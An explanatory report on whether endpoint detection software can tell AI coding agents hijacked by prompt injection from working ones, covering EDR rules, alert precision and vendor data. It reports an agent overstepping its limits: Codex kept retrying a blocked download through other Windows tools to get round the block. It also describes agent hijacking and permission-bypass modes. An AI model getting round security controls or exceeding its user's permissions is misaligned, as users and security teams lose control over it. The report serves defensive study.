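# Can endpoint malware detection tell a hijacked AI agent from a working one?

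## What does endpoint detection see, and what is a hijacked agent?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software for endpoints, the laptops and servers that people work on. It continuously records which programs start, which files change, and which network connections open, and compares that record with rules that describe how attackers tend to behave. When something matches, it alerts a human analyst, and in some cases it immediately stops the program.

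AI agents complicate this work. An agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out on a computer. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write programs, install software, run commands and read files that may hold passwords, as intruders do. An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, so that a program the user trusts works for the outsider. Whether EDR can tell a hijacked agent from one doing its job depends on what EDR records and how the two agents differ.

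### From signatures to behaviour

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, which are fragments or fingerprints of known malware. A signature match is seldom wrong, but a small change to the file can prevent one, and no signature exists for malware that nobody has seen. Heuristic scanners look more broadly for traits typical of malware. Some take a suspicious program apart and search its code for instructions common in malware. Others run the program in a sealed virtual machine and check whether it copies itself, overwrites files or tries to hide. Both methods rely on resemblance to older viruses, so they still miss new techniques, and they also flag some harmless programs.

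EDR shifted detection from examining files to monitoring activity on the running machine. Anton Chuvakin of the research firm Gartner named the category in 2013. Monitoring activity helps detect attackers who bring no malware and instead use the administrative tools already on the machine, which defenders call living off the land. These tools are genuine, so a signature scanner has nothing to find. A behavioural rule fires on particular actions, whatever program performs them. Examples from *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) include a document editor starting a command shell and one process injecting code into another.

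### One event, from sensor to analyst

*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes how a commercial EDR system, Carbon Black Cloud, works internally and prints one of its rules. The rule raises an alert if anything modifies /etc/rc.d, /etc/init.d or /etc/rc.local on a Linux or macOS machine. Those locations hold start-up scripts, which are lists of commands that the machine runs each time it boots.

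Suppose an administrator adds a line to /etc/rc.local so that a backup service starts with the server. A sensor on the server records the change as an event and sends it out in a continuous stream called telemetry. The system adds details about the device and passes the stream to the vendor's cloud, where a rule engine compares it with rules written by experts and finds a match with the rule for start-up changes. The system then looks up the reputation of the program and of its parent (the program that started it), drops alerts that fit known harmless patterns and groups similar ones. The remaining alerts go to a console in the customer's security operations centre (SOC), the team that examines alerts. An analyst can search the surrounding telemetry and must work out whether an administrator or an intruder changed the file. If the process had been known malware, the detection service would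 have instructed the sensor to terminate it.

Carbon Black's production system raises about one alert for every 1,500 events. The rules are so simple because there are so many events to check. One organisation's endpoints can produce trillions of events a day, according to Oliver and colleagues, and running a machine-learning model over all of them would cost too much.

The start-up rule is deliberately broad. It detects a change to the machine, regardless of how the program got the power to make it. An attacker who finds a new way to gain administrator rights still has to alter the file, which triggers the rule. But the backup service triggers it for the same reason. MITRE's *Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts* (2020), the catalogue entry the rule is based on, describes how administrators use these files to start custom services and how intruders use them to make malware survive a reboot.

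MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts* (2025) proposes a narrower rule that looks for a changed script followed by suspicious execution during start-up, with adjustable settings for which user made the change and how much time may pass. This rule would probably not flag the administrator, but it would delay the alert until the machine had restarted and the script had run, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as suspicious.

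Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) distinguishes blocking rules, which stop an action, from silent rules, which let it proceed and record it for tracking and grouping. If a rule wrongly matches an agent's action, blocking it interrupts somebody's work mid-task, while recording it silently only uses some storage and perhaps an analyst's time later. Sophos treats writes to the Windows start-up folder, which is similar to the Linux scripts above, as grounds for blocking, and its rule has already stopped a coding agent there.

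### The ATT&CK catalogue

EDR vendors label their rules with entries from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it began in 2013 in a research project on using endpoint telemetry to find intruders already inside a network. In the catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is a way of pursuing that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A procedure is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique in a real case.

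The start-up rule, for example, falls under the tactic Persistence, which MITRE defines as trying to maintain a foothold. The technique is the abuse of scripts that run at boot or logon, and the sub-technique narrows this to the start-up scripts of Unix-like systems. One recorded procedure is that of a group MITRE lists as Velvet Ant, which modified /etc/rc.local to keep its access to compromised network devices.

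In October 2026, the part of the catalogue that covers company networks and cloud systems held 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Older reports also use a tactic called Defense Evasion, which MITRE split in April 2026 into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking security tools) (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

An ATT&CK label describes what an attacker would gain from an action, but it is not evidence that an attacker was present. This limitation predates AI agents. Much of the catalogue describes the misuse of legitimate programs, and Oliver and colleagues note that many ATT&CK techniques are difficult or impossible to distinguish from normal activity.

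### How a coding agent runs on a laptop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex works. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the agent program on the laptop runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This loop repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message for the user.

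In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code is asked to fix failing tests. It might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. An EDR sensor would record that the agent's process holds an encrypted connection to the model provider and starts a shell, which starts a test runner, which opens many files. It would then record that a source file changed and the test runner started again. Programs that another program starts are its child processes, and together they form a tree with the agent near the root. According to Canale and Soulis, the tree often also includes helper programs that give the agent extra tools, and browsers that it drives. Some tools, however, run inside the agent's own process. When the agent edits a file this way, it starts no shell, and the telemetry shows only that the agent's process wrote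 to the file.

That account includes neither the request to fix the tests nor the model's reasoning. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, writes that traditional security logs mostly record what happened, so defenders have to work out why. The missing information is usually in the session record, the agent's own log of prompts, tool calls and results. Claude Code, for instance, saves this record to a plain text file on the user's machine, but an endpoint sensor does not automatically collect it. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, writes for Microsoft that local agents run as ordinary processes and that most security teams cannot see what they do. Microsoft was announcing a product to fix this, so it had reason to overstate the problem, but the description fits how EDR works.

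An agent's privileges make detection harder because it normally runs under the user's own account. Anthropic tells its customers that Claude Code can do anything the user can do from the command line. The operating system can therefore distinguish a developer reading a password file from the developer's agent reading it only by the name of the process and its place in the process tree. Running under the user's account also limits the agent. Changing /etc/rc.local requires root rights, the highest level of administrator access, so an agent under an ordinary account cannot do it unless the user has made it possible. The agent can still change the user's own start-up files, such as the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

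Agent makers add their own controls. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Recent versions instead start most interactive sessions in an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic says this model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unrecognised infrastructure or seem to have been prompted by hostile content. Codex has rules about when to ask the user, as well as a sandbox, which is a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands by default have no network access and can write only inside the project's folder and temporary directories.

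Users can switch nearly all of this off. In a permission-bypass mode, the agent acts without asking anyone to approve each step. Claude Code's version skips the safety checks as well as the prompts, even for changes to the user's terminal start-up files, and keeps only a few safeguards, such as a prompt before certain sweeping deletions. The equivalent Codex setting removes both the approvals and the sandbox. Anthropic warns that its bypass mode gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions, and tells users to run it only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. The mode removes the person who might have refused an action, but the process, account and child processes that EDR monitors stay the same. The sensor may record the bypass flag on the command line that started the agent.

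### Four agents that edit the same file

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. It works because the agent feeds web pages, source files and command output back to the model as text, alongside the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction. Labels in the prompt mark where each piece of text came from, but the model does not reliably take them into account. The US standards agency NIST uses the term agent hijacking for cases where an attacker plants such instructions in data the agent may read, and the agent then does something harmful that it wasn't meant to do.

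Picture a developer whose coding agent has root rights on a Linux machine, and take the start-up rule again.

A working agent does what its user asked and stays within what the user allowed. For example, a developer asks for the project's database to start whenever the machine boots, and the agent adds a line to /etc/rc.local.

A hijacked agent carries out an outsider's instructions. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests. One of the files it reads contains a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it by adding a line to /etc/rc.local that starts the outsider's program at every boot.

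An overstepping agent exceeds its user's wishes or permissions with no attacker involved. The developer again asks only for the tests to pass. The agent finds that they fail because the database is not running, and it edits /etc/rc.local so that the database starts at every boot, a change the developer would have refused. This can happen because the request was vague or because the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its users want.

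In the last case, an attacker controls the agent from the start. An intruder breaks into a machine, installs an agent and tells it to secure continued access, and the agent edits /etc/rc.local. Attackers do use AI in intrusions. For example, MITRE's October 2026 release includes a new entry for a campaign that MITRE describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

The rule fires correctly in all four cases, and the central event in the telemetry is the same each time, so an analyst would look for differences in the surrounding context. The intruder's agent follows a break-in and has no legitimate user, which makes it close to the problem that EDR vendors set out to solve. The hijacked agent and the overstepping agent show neither of those signs. The developer installed and started both, and they run under the developer's account during a task the developer assigned.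 The question for this report is whether endpoint detection can tell these two from the working agent.

Hijacking and overstepping need different responses. After a hijacking, the SOC has to find the source of the instruction and whatever the outsider gained, whereas an overstep may only require undoing the change and tightening the agent's permissions. Overstepping is also usually harder to define than hijacking, because it depends on what the user wanted. If the developer had said "do whatever it takes", the same edit to the same file might count as good work, and the SOC can't determine that from anything on the endpoint.

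### Counting right and wrong alerts

Claims about detection rely on a few ratios that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 agent sessions, and the agent was hijacked or overstepped in 20 of them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked or overstepping agent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Working agent | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert. Counting oversteps as attacks, it is 16 of 20 in this example, or 80%. A false positive is an alert set off by harmless activity, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that come from attacks, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four alerts are wrong, even though the detector errs on only one working session in twenty, because attacks are rare. The base rate, which is the share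 of all cases that are attacks, is 2% in this example and may well be far lower in practice.

A false-positive rate also means little unless you know what its author counted as a case. Suppose that each working session in the table produced 1,500 events and that a single event set off each alert. The 49 false alerts then came from 1.47 million harmless events, a rate of one in 30,000. A vendor could truthfully advertise either this per-event rate or the per-session rate, though the detector and the alerts an analyst has to review are the same.

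## How often are endpoint alerts wrong, and what reduces the errors?

Most endpoint alerts are false alarms, even on machines where no agent runs. For *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020) recorded a week of activity on 34 machines at Symantec that a product development team used for browsing, programming, testing and other routine work. The company's red team staged attacks on three of the machines that week. Symantec's EDR product raised 58,096 alerts, of which only 1,104 came from the attacks, a precision of 1.9%.

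An ordinary company would probably see a lower figure, since few face five attacks in a week on 34 machines. On the other hand, the researchers limited the product to 67 rules for ATT&CK techniques and kept those most prone to false alarms, because they had designed a method to handle the false alarms.

Many false alerts come from the catalogue of attack techniques on which detection rules are based. Hassan and colleagues ranked these techniques by how many of 93 known attack groups used them, and judged six of the top ten to be harmless on their own and common in normal work. For example, Chrome and Firefox can set off the rule for PowerShell, a Windows scripting shell. People who compile such catalogues try to list anything an attacker might do, which helps detectors catch more attacks but also produces more false alerts.

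Alerts from paying customers appear no more reliable. Oliver and colleagues had two groups of experts label alerts from Carbon Black's customers in 2024 or earlier, then reweighted the samples to match the real mix of alerts. Malicious alerts made up 0.15% of the sample from the team that writes the detection rules and 1.2% of the sample from the team that handles alerts for customers.

The most recent figure for the share of alerts that were malicious is higher, at nearly 9%. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), written for the security company Intezer, reports that customers' protection software had left more than half of their endpoint alerts unresolved, and that nearly 9% of those unresolved alerts were malicious. This figure leaves out the alerts that the software resolved by itself, and Intezer's own product judged which ones were malicious, so the gap between 9% and the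 older figures doesn't show that EDR has improved.

Successful attacks are rarer still. Yang, Iyer and Wang obtained records from a working SOC, which show 115 million network alerts and 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022, or about one successful attack for every ten million alerts. This ratio gives some idea of how low a base rate can be, but it isn't a precision, because one attack can raise many alerts and a failed attack is still an attack. Network sensors also differ from endpoint sensors.

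### False alarms that match the rule exactly

The best-known number in this field comes from one analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The remark appears in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the United Kingdom. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. The researchers recruited their small sample through senior managers, so none of these numbers is an estimate for the industry.

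The analysts interviewed distinguished alarms with no security-related event behind them from what one called benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches the condition it was written to detect but the activity is legitimate. One SOC received floods of accurate alerts about outdated versions of Java from companies that had reasons to keep them. Another had a furniture-trade customer whose sales of a certain table triggered database attack alerts because the product's name contained the words of a database command. Most of the false positives that analysts complained about were benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that this confusion of terms may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a significant problem.

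The administrator's backup service that sets off the rule for start-up scripts is a benign trigger too. A vendor can't remove such an alert by making the rule more accurate, because the rule already detects what it should, so someone has to know why the change happened. One analyst described a surge of unfamiliar network traffic that the SOC had to investigate, which came from a new security tool the organisation had deployed without telling anyone. Organisations are now deploying coding agents in much the same way, although AI-related alerts were still only 0.43% of the 16.9 million that Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers.

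### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that low precision follows from simple arithmetic when attacks are rare. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Attacks that raise an alert then make up rb of all cases, and harmless cases that raise one make up f(1 − b), so:

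precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and an outsider hijacks one of them. The company's detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average, it raises 0.9 alerts a day for the hijacked session and about 100 for the 9,999 working sessions, so its precision is about 0.9% and more than 99% of its alerts are wrong.

Even if the detector caught every hijacking, precision would rise only to 1%. Precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate, because that rate applies to nearly all the sessions. For at least half the alerts to be real, the detector can raise no more than 0.9 false alerts a day across 9,999 working sessions, which is a false-positive rate of 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

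| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

The base rate of one hijacked session in 10,000 is an assumption. If one session in 100 were hijacked, 48% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

Axelsson's example was a small site with a few dozen computers that logged a million records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He did not expect this to improve, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

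These rates are also hard to verify. A tester who runs a detector on 1,000 working sessions and sees no false alarms has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the detector in the example would have a precision of 3%. The tester would need more than 100,000 working sessions to see even ten false alarms at a rate of 0.009%. A company therefore can't use a small benchmark to judge whether a detector of hijacked agents will be usable, even if the detector scores well on it.

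By contrast, when the detector raises no alert, the session is almost always harmless. This doesn't show that the detector works, because if 9,999 sessions in 10,000 are harmless, a detector that never raised an alert would also be right 99.99% of the time.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Alert fatigue is the tendency of analysts to ignore alerts, or respond to them badly, because they receive so many. Axelsson found no experiments on it in computer security and turned to research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded from this research that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also thought that a high share of false alarms would teach a security officer to dismiss alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate each one.

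Alahmadi and colleagues describe a 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, in which a new $1.6 million malware detection tool detected the intruders' software and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing, and the attackers stole customers' card data. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk interrupting the business.

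The number of alerts is also a problem. SANS, a security training organisation, calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. Its 2025 survey found that two-thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams could not keep up and that nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. Surveys paid for by vendors report that even more alerts go unhandled. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) gives an average of 2,992 alerts a day, 63% of them unaddressed. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that more than half went uninvestigated in a survey for Crogl, which sells an AI product for investigating alerts. Vendors benefit from alarming numbers, but the SANS figure is not much lower.

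### Linking alerts by cause

Hassan and colleagues built a system called RapSheet to find the real attacks among Symantec's 58,096 alerts. It relies on a provenance graph, which shows which process, file or connection caused or influenced which other. An intrusion usually takes several steps, each step tends to cause the next, and the steps follow a rough order. A benign trigger often stands alone. RapSheet therefore scores chains of related alerts instead of single ones:

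1. The EDR rules run as usual, and every match becomes an alert with an ATT&CK label.
2. RapSheet builds a provenance graph from the machine's logs and marks the events that set off alerts.
3. It finds each process that raised an alert and has no earlier alert among its causes. From that process it follows the graph forward and gathers all the later alerts that the process led to, directly or through other processes and files.
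4. It sorts each group of alerts by time and merges repeats of the same technique by the same process.
5. It gives the group a score, and the analyst starts with the highest.

To score a group of alerts, RapSheet first gives each alert up to 15 points, which is twice the severity of the technique plus the likelihood that it succeeds, both rated from one to five. Where possible, these ratings come from another MITRE catalogue, which lists attack patterns. RapSheet then finds the group's longest series of alerts in the usual order of an intrusion, from getting in and running code to moving between machines and stealing data, skipping alerts that don't fit. It multiplies the points in that series to get the group's score.

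A group of four alerts worth nine points each scores 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561, if they occur in the order of an attack. If they occur in reverse order, no two of them form a series, so the score is nine.

RapSheet sorted the week's alerts into 681 groups, five of them real attacks. With the threshold low enough to keep all five, it removed 97.8% of the false groups, leaving about 15. An analyst would then have had about 20 groups to read instead of 58,096 alerts. Much of this reduction came from taking the order of the alerts into account. The ranking was much worse when the researchers simply multiplied the points of all the alerts in a group.

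Five attacks is a small sample, though, and three were variations of one exercise. The researchers also chose the threshold after they knew which groups were real. A SOC would have to set it in advance, and a slightly different attack could fall below it.

Coding agents would probably make the method less effective. If an agent's process sets off an alert early in its work, every later alert from the shells and scripts it starts joins the same group. The group grows over a long session, which makes it more likely that some of its alerts happen to fall in the order of an attack. A working agent that runs a script, looks through a folder and connects to another machine has already gone through several stages of an attack. This is an inference from how the scoring works, because Hassan and colleagues tested no agents.

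NoDoze, an older provenance system also from Hassan and others, compares the chain of events behind an alert with a database of the organisation's normal activity and gives rare chains a high score. Oliver and colleagues report that it removed 84% of false alerts in its original evaluation. NoDoze follows a single path through the graph, so it can miss the connection between alerts raised by separate processes that the same intruder started. It also depends on its record of normal activity, and in a company that has just adopted agents, much of what they do would be rare at first.

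### Grouping alerts by command line

Carbon Filter, the system that Oliver and colleagues built for Carbon Black, examines the command line of the process that triggered an alert. The command line is the text that started the process, including any options. The system uses little of the history behind the alert. The idea is that a small number of routine commands cause a large share of false alarms, and that an intruder who misuses a legitimate program usually has to give it unusual options.

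Carbon Filter learns from past alerts. It reduces each command line to a short code, giving similar command lines similar codes, and groups the codes into clusters. In one month of customer data, 102 million alerts formed 16,299 clusters, and 1,638 of these contained more than half the alerts. For each cluster, the system records what is normal for 28 other features, such as the program's reputation, its digital signature and the user account.

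For each new alert, Carbon Filter finds the nearest cluster. It dismisses the alert as false only if all 28 features also look normal for that cluster, because an intruder can give malware a legitimate program's name or misuse the program itself. If an alert fits no cluster, Carbon Filter scores it by how rare its command line and its combination of process and parent process have been over the past week on that machine, in that organisation and among all customers. If analysts find a real attack in a cluster, they mark the cluster as contaminated, and Carbon Filter scores all later alerts in that cluster the same way.

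Oliver and colleagues say in their summary that Carbon Filter removes 82% of false alerts and misclassifies at most 0.1% of malicious ones. In their detailed results, the system removed 82.5% of false alerts and no malicious ones from the rule writers' sample. In the sample from the team that handles customers' alerts, it removed 84% of false alerts but also 58 of 1,003 malicious ones, or about 6%. The 0.1% figure matches the share of removed alerts in that sample that were malicious, which was just under 0.1%. That share would be small for almost any filter, because nearly all alerts are false.

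The perfect result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers produced its 108 malicious alerts by duplicating 32 that experts had labelled, to match the real mix of alerts. A filter that misses none of 32 malicious alerts could still miss up to 9% in the long run.

The filter improves the ratio of real to false alerts about sixfold, raising precision from 0.15% to 0.9% in one sample and from 1.2% to 6.8% in the other. Analysts have far fewer alerts to read, but more than nine in ten of those are still false.

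The filter relies on routine work repeating itself, which may not hold for agents. A backup program runs the same command every night, but a language model composes its commands as it goes, so two agents with the same task may write them differently. If agents' commands still fall into clusters, the filter can learn to dismiss them, but it might then also dismiss a hijacked agent that used a similar command. If they don't, working agents will keep looking rare. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the filter may struggle with sophisticated attacks that imitate nearly all aspects of normal behaviour.

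### What it costs to trace causes

Carbon Filter's makers built it because they decided that provenance was too slow for a commercial product. In their comparison on a public set of 491 alerts, Carbon Filter took 0.002 seconds per alert, NoDoze about 10 and RapSheet about 54. One large customer received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day. At 54 seconds each, 38 million alerts would keep almost 24,000 servers busy around the clock.

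Oliver and colleagues had to adapt both competing systems to process alerts as they arrived. RapSheet was faster in its original evaluation, where it built the graph for 80% of alerts in under 10 seconds. Even if it ran five times faster, it would still be too slow at this scale. The comparison does not look like an attempt to discredit provenance, since Adam Bates co-wrote both the RapSheet and the Carbon Filter papers. A SOC could also combine the two approaches. In the same test, Carbon Filter dismissed 317 of the 491 alerts, which would leave 174 for the slower systems.

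Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed ten technical managers at companies that make or use EDR, most of them Chinese. All ten considered provenance-based systems more effective than ordinary EDR, and four already used or sold one. The cost of running these systems held the others back. From 37 valid responses to a follow-up questionnaire, the researchers derived the limits the industry would accept: a slowdown of less than 3% on the monitored machine, less than 20 MB of server memory per machine, graphs of fewer than 50 nodes, and fewer than 0.1 alarms per machine per day.

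Few academic systems come close to these limits. Of the 20 that Dong and colleagues reviewed, one had published how much it slowed monitored machines, and none had published how many alarms it raised per machine per day. Several needed more than 100 MB of server memory per machine, and one needed over 4,000 MB. RapSheet comes fairly near the limit on alarms. Its event counts imply about 100 machine-days of recording. It left the analyst 20 groups of alerts over that period, or about 0.2 per machine per day, compared with nearly 600 individual alerts per machine per day before grouping.

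A detector can stay within the limit on alarms and still have low precision. If the 10,000 agent sessions in the earlier example came from 1,000 laptops, the detector's 100 false alerts a day would average 0.1 per laptop. The company could investigate that many, but more than 99 in 100 alerts would still be false. Only two of the ten managers named accuracy as a factor in choosing a product. The rest argued that vendors could fix poor accuracy by updating rules or models.

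Storage also limits how far back the system can trace an alert's cause, because EDR products soon delete the events that led up to it. Symantec's product kept 1 GB on each machine by default, enough for a couple of days or perhaps a week, while intruders may stay for months. RapSheet deletes the parts of the graph that cannot connect one alert with another, which on average let a machine keep its history 2.7 times as long.

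### Commercial Windows telemetry blurs the causes

Researchers have mostly tested provenance on detailed Linux logs, which record every time a program reads or writes a file. Companies mostly keep sparser telemetry from commercial EDR products, and most of their workstations run Windows. Liu, Inam and colleagues found that both differences make provenance less precise (*How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, February 2026).

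Suppose one program writes to file A and then reads file B, and a second program later reads file A. A detailed log shows this order, so nothing from B can have reached the second program. Carbon Black's telemetry records that the first program opened each file, but not the individual reads and writes or when they stopped, so the program might have copied something from B into A. The graph has to include this possible link to avoid missing a real one, and such false links multiply with every file a long-running program opens.

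A simple trace includes more possible causes on Windows than on Linux, because separate Windows service programs handle many tasks that the Linux kernel handles invisibly, and telemetry records every program's contact with those services. In one test network, a single service was connected to more than 1,900 processes, and a simple trace treats all of them as possible causes of one another.

The researchers staged a three-week exercise in which an attacker spread through six machines. The graph of the attack had 33 nodes on the Linux file server and 3,173 on a Windows server. The attacker did not do the same things on both, so not all of the difference is due to Windows. Four shortcuts, such as ignoring services that pass no information between programs, made the Windows graphs 91% to 98% less complex. Even a 98% cut in the 3,173 nodes would leave about 63, more than the 50 that buyers wanted.

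RapSheet worked on Windows machines with a commercial product, and Liu and colleagues know of no other provenance system shown to work on such telemetry. But Hassan and colleagues had to supplement that telemetry with separately collected messages between Windows components, because without these messages the graph of an attack fell into disconnected pieces.

An agent may open hundreds of files in a session, all from one long-running process, and any of them could contain the instruction an outsider used to hijack it. If telemetry recorded only that the files were opened, each one would be an equally plausible cause of whatever the agent did next. Some products record even less. CrowdStrike's telemetry, as far as Liu and colleagues could tell, has many events for writing files and none for reading them.

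### The attacks among the alerts that nobody reads

Every filter hides some real attacks, and so does the common habit of leaving low-severity alerts unread. In February 2026 Intezer published a report on more than 25 million alerts from its customers. Its widely repeated figure for endpoint attacks missed this way is nearly 2%, but accounts differ on what the 2% is a share of.

Schonberg, announcing the report for Intezer, writes that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents began as alerts that the security software had rated low-severity or informational. A SOC that ignores such alerts would therefore miss about one endpoint incident in 50. Schonberg also gives a different version, in which 1.9% of the low-severity and informational endpoint alerts, or about one in 53, were real incidents. If each incident corresponds to one alert, both versions can be true only if there were about as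 many of these alerts as confirmed endpoint incidents. That would be odd, because low-severity alerts usually far outnumber incidents.

The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) uses confirmed incidents as the denominator, but makes an error when it applies the figure for all types of alert, nearly 1%, to an average organisation. It gives 1% of 450,000 alerts a year as 54 missed threats, when the correct answer is 4,500. The 54 makes sense as 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents. That would mean about 1.2% of all alerts were real, which is close to what other researchers have found, so confirmed incidents are the more believable denominator.

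Intezer has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that investigates every alert, and Schonberg is a product marketing manager there. The same product judged the alerts in the study. The Hacker News puts the accuracy of the product's verdicts at 98%, and Axelsson's argument applies to this number too. If the product wrongly classified 2% of harmless low-severity alerts as incidents, the study would find an incident rate of about 2% even if none of those alerts were real incidents.

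Intezer also scanned the memory of machines in 82,000 cases and found 2,600 active infections. The EDR software had already marked 51% of these as mitigated. If that is right, the software sometimes closes alerts about active infections before an analyst can review them.

If the figure is accurate, losing 2% of incidents may be acceptable for a SOC that can't read every alert. Carbon Filter lost more than that in one of its two samples. But the average doesn't show which incidents are lost. A hijacked agent that uses its ordinary tools under the developer's own account is likely to produce alerts that software rates as minor, so a policy that misses 2% of incidents overall could miss a much larger share of hijackings. Schonberg also makes a point that doesn't depend on Intezer's numbers: a SOC that never opens its low-severity alerts can't find out how many of them are attacks, and it never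 corrects the rules that rated those attacks too low.

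## Which alarms do working agents set off?

Working agents set off alarms about password theft, suspicious commands, odd downloads and programs set to restart automatically. Three security companies published evidence of this in 2026. Sophos tallied which of its rules agents' actions triggered, Intezer sorted about 73,000 AI-related alerts by cause, and Elastic reconstructed what one agent did on one laptop. Sophos describes no case of an outsider steering an agent, Intezer confirmed none, and Elastic's analysts could not decide what they had found. None of the three counted the sessions in which an agent set off no alarm, so their figures can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

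### What the rules catch agents doing

Sophos searched seven days of telemetry from Windows machines in June 2026 for rules that fired on programs an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs. It counted machines instead of alerts, so a rule that fired fifty times on one laptop counts once.

Of the hits on rules that block an action, 56.2% concerned credential access, the ATT&CK tactic of stealing account names and passwords. Another 28.8% concerned execution, which covers ways of running malicious code, and 4.1% came from a protection that stops programs with a low reputation score. A program that an agent has just written would probably have a low score, since hardly anyone has run it. None of the programs that Sophos examined in this group appeared malicious.

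The ranking is different for the silent rules, which only record an action. Evasion accounted for 38.5% of their hits, command and control (the traffic through which an attacker steers a machine) for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting child processes and writing commands in styles that attackers also use. Many of the behaviors agents share with intruders are too minor for any vendor to block, but Sophos does block a few serious ones.

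The most common credential rule made up 42.6% of credential hits. It fires when a program uses Windows' built-in encryption service to decrypt passwords and other secrets that a browser has saved. GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents, includes a browsing skill that does this through PowerShell, and Sophos shows Claude Code using it. Sophos considers the case almost certainly harmless, because the agent was automating a browser session, but still thinks the rule should fire.

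In another case, which is harder to explain, Claude Code was running in permission-bypass mode when it shut down the open browser and ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. The same record shows a command that listed the entries in Windows' own password store. Sophos writes that the listing alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call. It doesn't report what the user had asked for.

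Some of the execution alerts come from the way agents format text in PowerShell. It resembles formatting that attackers used to disguise their commands, which Sophos wrote a rule to catch more than five years ago. Sophos has already narrowed the rule so that it flags less of the agents' PowerShell.

### An agent that tried another tool

In one of Sophos' examples, OpenAI's Codex kept trying to download the Python installer after a rule blocked it. The source was python.org, the language's official site, but Codex used a Windows certificate-management utility that attackers often use to fetch malware. A second after the block, it tried again, saving the file to a different place. About ten minutes later it tried several more variations, and three seconds after the last one it switched to a Windows utility for background file transfers, which a different rule blocked.

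The file was genuine and the task was ordinary, but it led to at least five blocked attempts. Sophos points out that switching tools after a block used to suggest a live attacker, because a simple script would just fail. Today, the same pattern may come from a coding agent that is having trouble installing something.

Codex was less clearly in the right. After security software blocked a download, the agent looked for a way around the block. If the company had blocked such downloads on purpose, many people would call this overstepping, even though the user presumably wanted Python installed. Sophos classes the episode as benign because no attacker was involved, and the other vendors mostly sort their cases the same way. Their counts therefore don't separate working agents from overstepping ones.

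### How much the Sophos figures can support

Sophos doesn't publish how many machines ran agents that week, how many of those machines triggered nothing, or how many alerts it counted in total. Credential rules accounted for 56.2% of the hits, but without those figures readers can't work out the chance that an agent will trigger one, which could be one in three or one in 3,000.

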